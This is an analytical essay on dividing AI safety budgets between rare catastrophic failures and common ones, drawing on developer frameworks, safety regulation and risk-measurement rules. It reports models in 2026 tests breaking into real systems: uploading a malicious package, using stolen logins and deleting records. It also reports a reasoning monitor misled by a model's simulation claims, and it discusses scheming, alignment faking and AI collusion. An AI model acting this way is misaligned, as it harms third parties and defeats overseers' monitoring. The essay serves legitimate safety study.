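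The updates since February have been modest. Anthropic stated more clearly in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause. Version 3.2 let a trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new weapons, and version 3.4 refined the one for automated research. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current in early December.

Version 3.0 also removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund find no explanation in the policy, but suggest that Anthropic may have come to see these risks as unlikely to be catastrophic. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. C's $100 billion loss might not meet that standard.

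### The roadmap and the Risk Reports

The policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which Anthropic will grade its own progress. Anthropic explains that some safety work is hard to prioritize and fund because it needs help from many teams and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The company thus acknowledges that incentives might lead ordinary budgeting to neglect such work, even if everyone agreed on the risks.

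There is some evidence that the roadmap leads to completed work. One goal was to match or exceed the success of hundreds of outside participants in a reward scheme at finding ways around the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. By April, according to Anthropic (2026), it had also launched ambitious security research projects. But the company chooses the goals and can change them, and completing one doesn't show how much harm the work prevented or whether other work would have prevented more.

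Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each danger on its list, the report must include the evidence about the models, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain in it whether the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic comes closest to expected-harm reasoning in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which argues that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The report makes a similar claim about unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. It also considers how likely each kind of misalignment is and how likely Anthropic is to contain the damage. The argument is structured much like Srivastava and Sah's formula.

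However, these conclusions are expressed in words, and the rule requires numbers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" because its models had broken into outside systems during tests. If "low" means twice the old risk, the best budget would change only a little, but if it means ten times, most of the money might have to move. The ratings also don't show how much harm each additional dollar would prevent.

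Listing a risk does not guarantee protection against it either. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports another finding from the August document. For 11 months, the classifiers against biological weapons did not cover contractors' exchanges with Anthropic's models. The company had already made biological weapons one of its highest priorities and built the safeguard, so a low ranking can't explain the gap.

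### Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels for three kinds of risk: misuse, AI research by AI, and misalignment. DeepMind has also published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

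Six outside reviewers examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised DeepMind for publishing it but found that it never defines severe harm. Elsewhere, DeepMind says such harm would "significantly harm humanity" and leaves it to society to decide what qualifies. The reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included any single incident with losses above $1 billion. Without a definition, nobody can estimate the expected harm or tell whether a failure like C is in scope.

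| Document | What counts as severe | Would C count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Only with thousands of casualties |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Yes |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence | Possibly not |
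| DeepMind's scheming safety case | Not defined | Unclear |

The reviewers also could not tell whether the safety case covered harm from ordinary mistakes. They noted that a disaster doesn't require stealth and gave the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Their other example, Knight Capital's faulty trading software, is weaker because that loss was less than half their $1 billion threshold.

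An AI system with permission to change important software could presumably cause an accident like CrowdStrike's without any hidden goal. A developer that looks for severe harm only under misuse, misalignment and automated research could miss this kind of accident. But the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and worked from published material, so the company may have definitions and analyses they did not see. They also could not establish whether DeepMind used the safety case when it decided to release the model.

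### Measures that satisfy outsiders

Expected-harm budgeting assumes that a developer chooses the safety measures that remove the most risk for their cost. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when that assumption holds. In this paper, the cost of a measure includes any reduction in the AI system's usefulness to the developer.

It holds for a developer that cares about the right risks but is in a hurry, for example because a less careful rival is close behind. It can also hold for one that cares less, if well-informed employees have some bargaining power. Suppose the company will give up a fixed amount to keep them from leaving. The employees can then ask for whichever measures they think reduce risk most within that limit.

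The assumption fails when the pressure comes from people who judge safety differently, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then has a reason to choose whatever satisfies them most cheaply. Outside assessors may focus on points they can defend to their audience. Lawmakers have to name measures in advance and prefer ones an inspector can check. A very effective measure may not be chosen because it is hard to explain or verify.

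This could lead the developer to spend too little on C or too much. Suppose the developer knows the true figures, but outsiders give it only a tenth of the credit it deserves for preventing C, because nobody can see a disaster that did not happen. The developer would spend nothing on C, and $14.5 million of expected harm would remain. If outsiders instead feared C so much that they gave six times too much credit, C would get $4.4 million, and about $14.5 million of expected harm would again remain. The developer's estimates are already correct in both cases, so better estimation would not change either budget.

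Redwood Research argues that cases with this sort of outside pressure may be the more important ones, but it offers no data on what developers do. OpenAI's two frameworks partly fit the argument, since the company wrote a separate document, with a different threshold, for its legal duties. This shows that outside rules affect what a developer documents, but not that they moved money towards less useful measures.

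### The testing incidents of 2026

In 2026 several developers found that models under test had broken into real outside systems. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, all in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target's computer. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

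In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, then downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records.

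Anthropic had seen milder recklessness in earlier models, but its pre-release tests gave no warning of anything this serious. It had never run an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and that couldn't be solved within the systems the model was supposed to attack.

Testing missed this failure because nobody had thought to test the situation in which it occurred, not because there were too few runs. When Anthropic later reconstructed the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so two runs would have had a 96% chance of revealing the problem. Two newer models behaved this way about 30% of the time, and ten runs would have had a 97% chance of revealing it in either one. But Anthropic knew what to look for when it built the reconstruction. Beforehand, this was one of a vast number of situations it might have tried,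 and finding it could have meant paying to test many others.

Detection was slow, taking at least six months for one incident. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan had missed some relevant transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting material for the outside evaluator METR. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

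Better monitoring might have stopped the attacks in progress, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor.

The immediate cause was a mistake in setting up the exercises, and Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. A mistake can still reflect poor allocation if a developer spends too little on monitoring or on checking its partners' work. Anthropic has since added monitoring and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards, but this does not show that it was wrong to leave these measures out before. Judging that would require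 knowing what the company expected them to cost and how much harm it expected them to prevent.

Misconfiguration can't explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Other companies had incidents too, including one that Meta confirmed, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).

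These incidents are weak evidence that developers neglect failures like C. They did far less damage than C would, and they happened because Anthropic was testing for a severe danger with the models' usual cyber safeguards switched off. Schwarzer and Niekum warned about this kind of hazard. Anthropic also kept running cybersecurity tests after it removed cyber operations from its policy in February, so the policy doesn't list everything the company tests.

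The incidents are better evidence for the outside reviewers' concern about DeepMind's safety case. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. The models entered real systems without the stealth that DeepMind treats as necessary for severe harm, although the harm they caused was much smaller.

### What developers publish about spending

None of these frameworks gives a budget for each type of risk. Anthropic makes a senior employee responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources" to its policy, but doesn't define "sufficient". The policy's detailed requirements for Risk Reports don't include spending. OpenAI's frameworks describe the safeguards needed for each danger but don't give their cost.

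A few figures give some idea of the effort involved, though none can be converted into a share of a safety budget. Anthropic's policy once gave 1% of computing power as a figure for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities in tests. In 2024 the company replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort it would expect from an attacker. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four months of one person's full-time work.

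The number of dangers a developer lists does not show how much it spends on them. Three of OpenAI's five research categories could together cost more or less than a single tracked category. The absence of published figures also does not show that spending is low.

Full accounts of spending would be hard to interpret too, because many measures address several risks. For example, preventing theft of a model protects against both biological weapons and cyberattacks, so any split of the cost between them is partly arbitrary. The accounts would also need to list testing and mitigation separately, because a company could spend a lot on measuring a danger and little on preventing it.

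To judge whether a developer neglects severe failures, an outsider would need the company's estimates of each danger and of how much each safeguard reduces it, as well as the amounts spent. Suppose a company reported spending $2 million each on A, B and C. With the figures in the three-failure example, that is the best possible budget. If C's true expected harm were ten times higher, C should get $5.1 million, and the same budget would seriously neglect it. If no safeguard against C worked, the $2 million spent on it would be wasted.

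## What other budget rules protect against severe failures?

Expected-harm budgeting gives C $2 million of the developer's $6 million when the figures are correct, but nothing when the developer badly underestimates C. Regulators and risk managers in other fields use rules that cap the probability of a disaster, count only the worst years, or require certain safeguards however unlikely the disaster is.

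### Tolerability limits

A tolerability limit is a maximum acceptable probability for harm of a given severity, set before anyone compares costs. Unlike a ring-fenced fund, which sets an amount of money, it sets the result that the money has to achieve.

Suppose a regulator caps C's yearly chance at 1 in 100,000, a tenth of its present level. If safeguards work by making C rarer, the developer must spend enough on C that e^(−x/2) = 0.1, where x is the spending in millions of dollars. That gives x = 2 × ln 10, or about $4.6 million. A and B share the remaining $1.4 million, which leaves about $7.1 million of expected harm from each. Adding the $1 million left from C brings total expected harm to $15.1 million, compared with $11.0 million under the split that minimizes it.

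The last dollar spent on C removes 50 cents of expected harm, while another dollar spent on A or B would remove $3.53. The limit therefore makes sense only to someone who thinks a dollar of harm from C is about seven times as bad as a dollar of harm from A. The limit would have no effect if the budget were $13.8 million or more, because the best split would then give C at least $4.6 million anyway.

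Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), combines limits on risk with a comparison of costs and benefits, objecting that the comparison alone puts no upper bound on risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. An activity in the "unacceptable" region has to change or stop whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. In the "tolerable" region, people accept a risk for its benefits, as long as the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. In the "broadly acceptable" region, regulators don't usually press for more safety.

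HSE treats a person's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. It treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both. HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", partly because most industries keep risks well below them.

Limits on individual risk would do nothing about C, because if C killed 10,000 people somewhere in the world, any one person's yearly chance of dying in it would be about 1 in 8 billion. HSE separately treats a chance above 1 in 5,000 a year of killing 50 or more people in a single accident as intolerable. It based this limit on the risk from industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements.

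A common way to extend this criterion is to lower the permitted chance in proportion to the number of deaths. An accident that killed 10,000 people would then have a limit of 1 in a million. The developer could not meet this limit, because spending the whole $6 million on C would only reduce its chance to 1 in 200,000. The developer would have to find more money or withdraw the system. However, HSE cautions that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites.

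A limit also protects against C only if the estimate of C's probability is roughly right. A developer who puts the chance at 1 in a million will think it already complies and spend nothing. A developer could also list ten routes to the same disaster separately, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000, and every one would pass. HSE's method avoids this by adding up the chances of all accidents at a site that would kill a given number of people or more. But that total covers only one site, and if 100 AI developers each just met the limit for C, the chance of a disaster at at least one of them would be about 1 in 1,000 a year.

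### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers also have to reduce tolerable risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The standard definition comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it requires are in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would avert.

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure must be worth more than it costs. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that under ALARP an employer may have to adopt a measure that costs more than it is worth, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

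HSE has no formula for where gross disproportion begins, but its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb. Costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones. Applied to C, these factors give the following results:

| Costs may exceed benefits by a factor of | Spending on C | C's yearly chance afterwards |
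|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit analysis) | $3.2 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| 2 | $4.6 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | $5.4 million | 1 in 150,000 |
| 10 | $7.8 million | 1 in 500,000 |

The right factor for C is unclear. The risk to any one person is tiny, which suggests a factor of 2, but HSE also tells employers to consider how severe a major accident would be. With a factor of 10 for C and 2 for A and B, the developer would have to spend $17 million, nearly three times its budget.

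The ALARP test sets the size of a safety budget and doesn't divide up a fixed one. A developer with only $6 million could still use the factors as weights, counting harm from C ten times and harm from A and B twice. C would then get $4.1 million, and $13.8 million of expected harm would remain.

A large factor offers some protection against bad estimates. With a factor of 10 and no fixed budget, the developer spends some money on C unless they underestimate its chance more than fiftyfold. A developer who puts that chance at 1 in a million, a hundred times too low, still spends nothing on C.

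In practice, inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with established good practice rather than calculating a ratio. HSE acknowledges that a new technology may have no relevant good practice, in which case employers have to compare the risk with the cost of reducing it. There seems to be no established good practice for preventing severe AI failures.

The ALARP test can also lead to overspending. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), an independent review for the British government, found that the test sometimes works as a "ratchet" that pushes risks ever lower for negligible benefit. One example is the target for radiation reaching people outside a nuclear site, which is 0.02 millisieverts a year. Regulators calculated it by taking a broadly acceptable risk of death of 1 in a million a year and assuming that each sievert adds a 5% risk of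 fatal cancer. A transatlantic flight delivers about 0.08 millisieverts, and the average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year.

This target isn't a legal limit, but the Taskforce says companies and regulators treat it as something to achieve. In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose targets because typical doses had fallen, although its risk estimates had hardly changed.

In this example, the overspending was on small, routine exposures, which are more like A than C. A rule meant to favour safety can therefore draw money towards harms that are easy to measure. The Taskforce also complains that the nuclear industry reduces risks one at a time without considering the whole portfolio, including the harm from burning gas while nuclear projects are delayed.

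The UK government responded in March 2026 with a plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry by the end of the year. An expert panel was to clarify the three risk regions by June. The new risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September, according to *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). HSE (2025) is separately reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind its tolerability limits.

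### Who should set the limits?

The Taskforce argues that elected governments should decide how much nuclear risk is tolerable, because the decision depends on how society values the benefits and dangers. It says the government failed to decide, so regulators had to, and they set some targets too strictly.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West reach a similar conclusion about AI, but they have the opposite worry, that the people now setting the limits are making them too weak. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who helped found the study of nuclear risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 1 death per 10,000 people a year, which is comparable to the everyday risks that people normally accept. He thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate the risk and let others decide what level is acceptable.

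Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over that decision. They describe several ways in which this weakens the limits:

- Companies use a supposed arms race with China, and speculative threats to human existence, to argue for adopting AI quickly.
- Developers promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining it or giving a maximum probability.
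- Developers use safety cases to set their own targets, although the purpose of a safety case is to show that a system meets a target derived from an accepted level of risk.
- General tests of what a model can do replace tests of a particular system in the setting where people will use it.

Engineers in other industries can put numbers on such promises. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of safety integrity levels, which specify how often a safeguard may fail when needed. At the lowest of the four levels, it may fail up to 10% of the time, and at the highest, no more than 0.01%. The limit on C requires a tenfold reduction, which would correspond only to the lowest level.

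Their main concern is military AI, and their evidence comes mostly from company and government publications. This evidence shows that limits are vague or missing, but not how much extra harm results. Some newer frameworks, including the one OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, define severity, but a tolerability limit also needs a maximum probability.

Starr also associated deciding by expected harm alone with autocratic government, because the decision becomes almost automatic and leaves no room for public values. That is an objection to letting technical staff choose the rule, but an elected legislature could consider the alternatives and still prefer to decide by expected harm.

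### Value-at-risk and the tail average

Banks often measure risk by value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed in only a small share of periods, such as 1% for a 99% value-at-risk. In the three-failure example, A costs about $10 million every year and B adds $100 million in one year out of ten, so the 99% value-at-risk is $110 million. C happens in only 0.01% of years, so the value-at-risk would still be $110 million if C cost $100 trillion.

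A developer minimizing value-at-risk would spend $4.6 million on B, just enough to push its yearly chance below 1%, where it would drop out of the calculation too. The other $1.4 million would go to A. Value-at-risk would fall from $110 million to about $5 million, but C would get nothing, and $16.0 million of expected harm would remain. Minimizing value-at-risk has much the same effect as rounding small probabilities down to zero.

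The tail average, also called expected shortfall or conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. C causes a $100 billion loss in one of every 100 of those years, so it adds $1 billion to the average. A and B add about $110 million, which brings the tail average to about $1.1 billion, with nine-tenths of it from C.

Minimizing the tail average would put the whole $6 million into C, assuming that spending on B makes it less likely but no less harmful when it happens. Spending on B would begin to remove it from the worst years only once its chance fell below 1%, and reaching that point would take most of the budget. Putting everything into C would cut C's chance to about 1 in 200,000 but leave $20.5 million of expected harm, nearly twice as much as the best split. A planner could avoid such an extreme result by minimizing a weighted mix of expected harm and the tail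 average, but would have to choose the weights.

The tail average also depends heavily on the estimated probability of C. If the developer thought C had a 1-in-a-million chance of happening, C would appear to add only $10 million to the tail average. The developer would then minimize the tail average by spending the whole $6 million on B.

### Rules about design

Aviation regulators combine a probability target with a design rule. As Navaie describes, a catastrophic failure of a commercial aircraft should have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. American and European rules for large airliners also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

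Suppose a plane would crash if one part failed, and that part has a 1-in-10-billion chance of failing in any hour. Another plane would crash only if two independent parts failed in the same hour, and each part has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing in any hour. Both planes have the same calculated risk, which meets the target, but the rules allow only the second design. If a hidden defect made one part certain to fail, the first plane would crash, while the second would still have only a 1-in-100,000 chance of crashing each hour.

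Nuclear engineers call a similar approach defence in depth. HSE expects nuclear plants to have multiple barriers, with backups that differ from one another and are physically separate. It also prefers designs that avoid a danger over designs that need equipment to control it. For this reason, it would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. In that design, cooling water that turns to steam can speed up the reaction, which produces more heat and more steam. An inspector can reject the design without estimating how often this would happen.

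An AI developer could follow a similar rule by giving an agent no access to systems it doesn't need. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that AI safety cases put too little weight on such choices. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. By contrast, much of the work on AI safety cases focuses on showing that a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues suggest that developers should also consider changing how they train a model, for example to limit what it learns about weapons.

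For C, a design rule might require a second independent barrier. Suppose the barrier costs $3 million and reduces C's expected harm as much as any other $3 million spent on C would. A and B then get $1.5 million each, and $11.7 million of expected harm remains, only slightly more than under the best split. The developer would have to buy the barrier even if it thought C had a 1-in-a-million chance of happening. The rule also avoids the problem with remedies that can't be bought in part, because it requires the whole barrier.

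The rule becomes expensive if each barrier costs a lot or there are many severe failures. If the barrier cost $5 million and worked as well as $5 million of other spending on C, $16.4 million of expected harm would remain. If the developer had three failures as severe as C and each needed a $3 million barrier, they would cost $9 million in total. The rule also requires someone to decide which dangers are credible enough to need a second barrier.

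### Safeguards that fail together

Defence in depth works well only if the layers fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they all fail in the same circumstances, which is no better than using one technique.

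If a shared weakness defeats all ten techniques even 1% of the time, the combined failure rate is at least 1%, which is 100 million times the rate for independent failures. A developer who assumed independence would greatly overestimate how much its spending had reduced the risk of C.

To see how much real techniques might overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven ways of training or designing AI systems to be safe against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current practice:

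- training a model on people's ratings of its answers
- training it on another AI's ratings
- having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model

All three techniques could fail under the same five conditions. AI abilities might grow extremely fast or far, or a model might learn early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals. Later training on a narrow task might cause misbehaviour in many other areas, as has happened in experiments. Good work might be as hard to recognize as to produce. Finally, a model might behave well in training but dangerously in new situations. The second and third techniques could also fail if AI systems colluded.

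Dung and Mai suggest combining techniques with different weaknesses. One candidate is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Another is representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns inside a model that are linked to concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai, the only weakness these two clearly share is that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. Six of the seven techniques they analyse have that weakness. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would answer questions without pursuing goals. It would probably be less capable than its rivals, so companies would have little reason to choose it.

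Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement rather than on experiments. Two techniques that are vulnerable to the same condition won't necessarily fail on the same occasions, so the comparison doesn't measure how often several would fail together. They also left out monitoring and testing, which they think could be useful extra layers because these work so differently from the techniques compared.

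Their argument still affects how a developer should choose its next safeguard. Suppose an existing safeguard against C fails 10% of the time. One possible addition fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing safeguard also fails. Another fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing one. Adding the first would leave a combined failure rate of 5%, while adding the second would leave 2%, so a developer who tested each safeguard separately would choose the wrong one.

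### Precaution and worst cases

Precautionary rules are meant for dangers whose probability nobody can estimate well. In 1992, a United Nations conference adopted a version under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This version doesn't specify how much to spend.

HSE applies the principle under two conditions. First, there must be good reason to think serious harm might occur, based on evidence or a plausible account of how it would happen, even if the chance is remote. Second, the evidence must be too uncertain for an ordinary risk assessment. HSE then works from a credible scenario, anywhere from the most likely bad case to the worst possible one. For example, it may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer and control it strictly. An AI developer could similarly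 assume that an attacker will obtain whatever dangerous help its model can give.

Strict versions of the precautionary principle ban anything that might cause a catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such rules can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Releasing an AI system might enable a cyberattack, but holding it back might delay a vaccine or leave the market to a less careful company. A strict rule could therefore forbid both choices, unless the people applying it count only the risks of release.

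Sunstein instead proposes a catastrophic harm principle, under which regulators should give special attention to catastrophic risks, even those with a low or unknown probability, and be willing to pay for a margin of safety. They should also consider what the precautions cost and whether those precautions create catastrophic risks of their own. This avoids forbidding everything, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be. In the three-failure example, the principle would support giving C more than $2 million, but no specific amount.

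The worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin, is more definite. Under this rule, the developer chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If safeguards only make B and C rarer, the worst year is one in which both happen, however the developer divides the money. Spending can reduce only the steady losses from A in that year, so the developer puts all $6 million into A. If safeguards instead reduce the damage from each failure, the developer puts all the money into C.

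Minimax regret is less extreme. A budget's regret is the extra harm it leaves compared with the best budget for the true probability. The rule selects the budget whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the developer knows the figures for A and B, but knows only that C's yearly chance is between zero and 1 in 1,000.

| Money for C | Regret if C is impossible | Regret if C's chance is 1 in 1,000 |
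|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $80.7 million |
| $2.0 million | $2.9 million | $20.4 million |
| $3.3 million | $5.7 million | $5.7 million |
| $5.1 million | $11.4 million | $0 |

Giving C $3.3 million limits the regret to $5.7 million. If C's chance is 1 in 10,000, that budget leaves $12.1 million of expected harm, only about $1 million more than the best split would leave. But the result depends on the top of the range. If the developer thought C's chance could be as high as 1 in 100, the rule would give C $5.5 million. The colleague who adds imaginary catastrophes to the list could also distort this rule by insisting on a high upper limit.

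### If nobody knows how likely C is

The rules differ most when the developer's best estimate is wrong. The table compares the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000 with a mistaken one of 1 in a million, for a fixed budget of $6 million.

| Rule | Money for C, correct estimate | Expected harm that remains | Money for C, mistaken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $2.0 million | $11.0 million | $0 |
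| Limit of 1 in 100,000 | $4.6 million | $15.1 million | $0 |
| ALARP factors as weights | $4.1 million | $13.8 million | $0 |
| 99% value-at-risk | $0 | $16.0 million | $0 |
| 99% tail average | $6.0 million | $20.5 million | $0 |
| Required $3 million barrier | $3.0 million | $11.7 million | $3.0 million |
| Minimax regret, chance from 0 to 1 in 1,000 | $3.3 million | $12.1 million | $3.3 million |

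Only the required barrier and minimax regret still protect against C when the estimate of its probability is a hundred times too low. When the estimate is correct, they leave only slightly more expected harm than the best split, although that depends on the barrier's price and the range chosen for C's probability. Neither would help with a failure nobody had thought of, and the barrier could fail along with the existing safeguards.

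A tolerability limit can work without a reliable estimate if the developer must prove it meets the limit. Navaie doubts that aviation's one-in-a-billion target would make sense for AI alignment, which lacks aviation's accident statistics, well-defined failures and stable conditions. Navaie proposes instead that safety claims should require stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

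That standard could be very demanding for C. Showing from clean records alone that C's yearly chance is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 years' worth of realistic traffic. If the developer could show only that the chance is at most 1 in 1,000, it would need safeguards that made C a hundred times rarer. Those would cost $9.2 million, so with $6 million to spend, the developer could not release the system.

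## Should money for rare, severe failures be ring-fenced?

Ring-fencing stops the people who divide the rest of a safety budget from spending the reserved money on other failures. If the developer in the three-failure example reserves $2 million for C, its managers can't move that money to A or B, however small they think C's expected harm is. Unlike a required barrier, a reserve leaves the choice of safeguard open, so whoever runs it can look for the best use of the money and change course.

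### When a reserve pays for itself

Suppose the developer has two estimates of C's expected harm, $10 million a year and $100,000 a year, and its managers budget by the lower one. Without a reserve, they spend $3 million each on A and B and nothing on C. Reserving $2 million for C would leave $2 million each for A and B.

| | Expected harm with nothing for C | Expected harm with $2 million reserved | Effect of the reserve |
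|---|---|---|---|
| Higher estimate is right | $14.5 million | $11.0 million | Saves $3.4 million |
| Lower estimate is right | $4.6 million | $7.4 million | Costs $2.8 million |

If p is the chance that the higher estimate is right, the reserve lowers expected harm when p × 3.4 is greater than (1 − p) × 2.8. That is true when p is above about 45%.

A $500,000 reserve would save $1.6 million if the higher estimate were right and cost about $570,000 if the lower one were, so it breaks even when the higher estimate has about a 26% chance of being right. The smaller reserve is easier to justify because the first dollars spent on C achieve the most, and they come from the least productive spending on A and B.

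Both results depend on money working as well against C as against A and B. If each million spent on C removed 22% of its remaining harm instead of 39%, the break-even chance would rise to about 73% for the larger reserve and 50% for the smaller one.

A planner who weighted both estimates by their probability would not need a reserve. C's expected harm would be p × $10 million + (1 − p) × $100,000, where p is the probability that the higher estimate is right. C gets money once its expected harm passes $2.23 million, or when p is above about 21.5%. If the two estimates are equally likely, the expected harm is about $5 million and C gets $1.1 million.

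| Chance that the higher estimate is right | Nothing for C | $500,000 reserved | $2 million reserved | Best split for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.6 million | $5.9 million | $7.8 million | $5.6 million |
| 30% | $7.5 million | $7.4 million | $8.5 million | $7.4 million |
| 50% | $9.5 million | $9.0 million | $9.2 million | $8.8 million |
| 90% | $13.5 million | $12.1 million | $10.7 million | $10.7 million |

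A reserve cannot reduce expected harm below the level in the last column. The case for a reserve therefore depends on managers who won't average honestly and instead use the lower figure, perhaps because it is the median or because it is convenient.

But the same organization usually decides whether to have a reserve, and managers who prefer the low estimate will see no need for one. A reserve is more likely to help if an outsider, such as a regulator or donor, sets it, or if a board sets it before money gets tight. In a passage in Ord's *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (2021), Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon argue that timing matters because governments prepare more after a disaster and then let the preparations lapse. For example, governments tighten financial regulation after a crisis and loosen it before the next one. Hilton and Baylon suggest protected budgets as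 one remedy.

### OpenAI's 20%

The best-known reserve in AI safety was a promise of computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left.

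Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never came close to getting that share. About half a dozen anonymous sources said that the team received far less in OpenAI's regular allocation, which was reassessed every quarter, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more. Tech Brew cites a later *New Yorker* report that put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

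OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The sources disagreed about when the problem began. Most said it got worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, which left the team without Sutskever's influence, but one said it had been there from the start.

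The pledge was also too vague to enforce. One source said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI would not yet have broken its promise when it disbanded the team, even if the team had received only the share that the *New Yorker* reported. Although the pledge named an amount, executives kept control of the money, so it was not ring-fenced.

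Executives may also have had a safety argument for spending elsewhere. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. Such testing might have been a better use of the computing power, but ring-fencing is meant to stop managers from acting on that kind of judgement alone.

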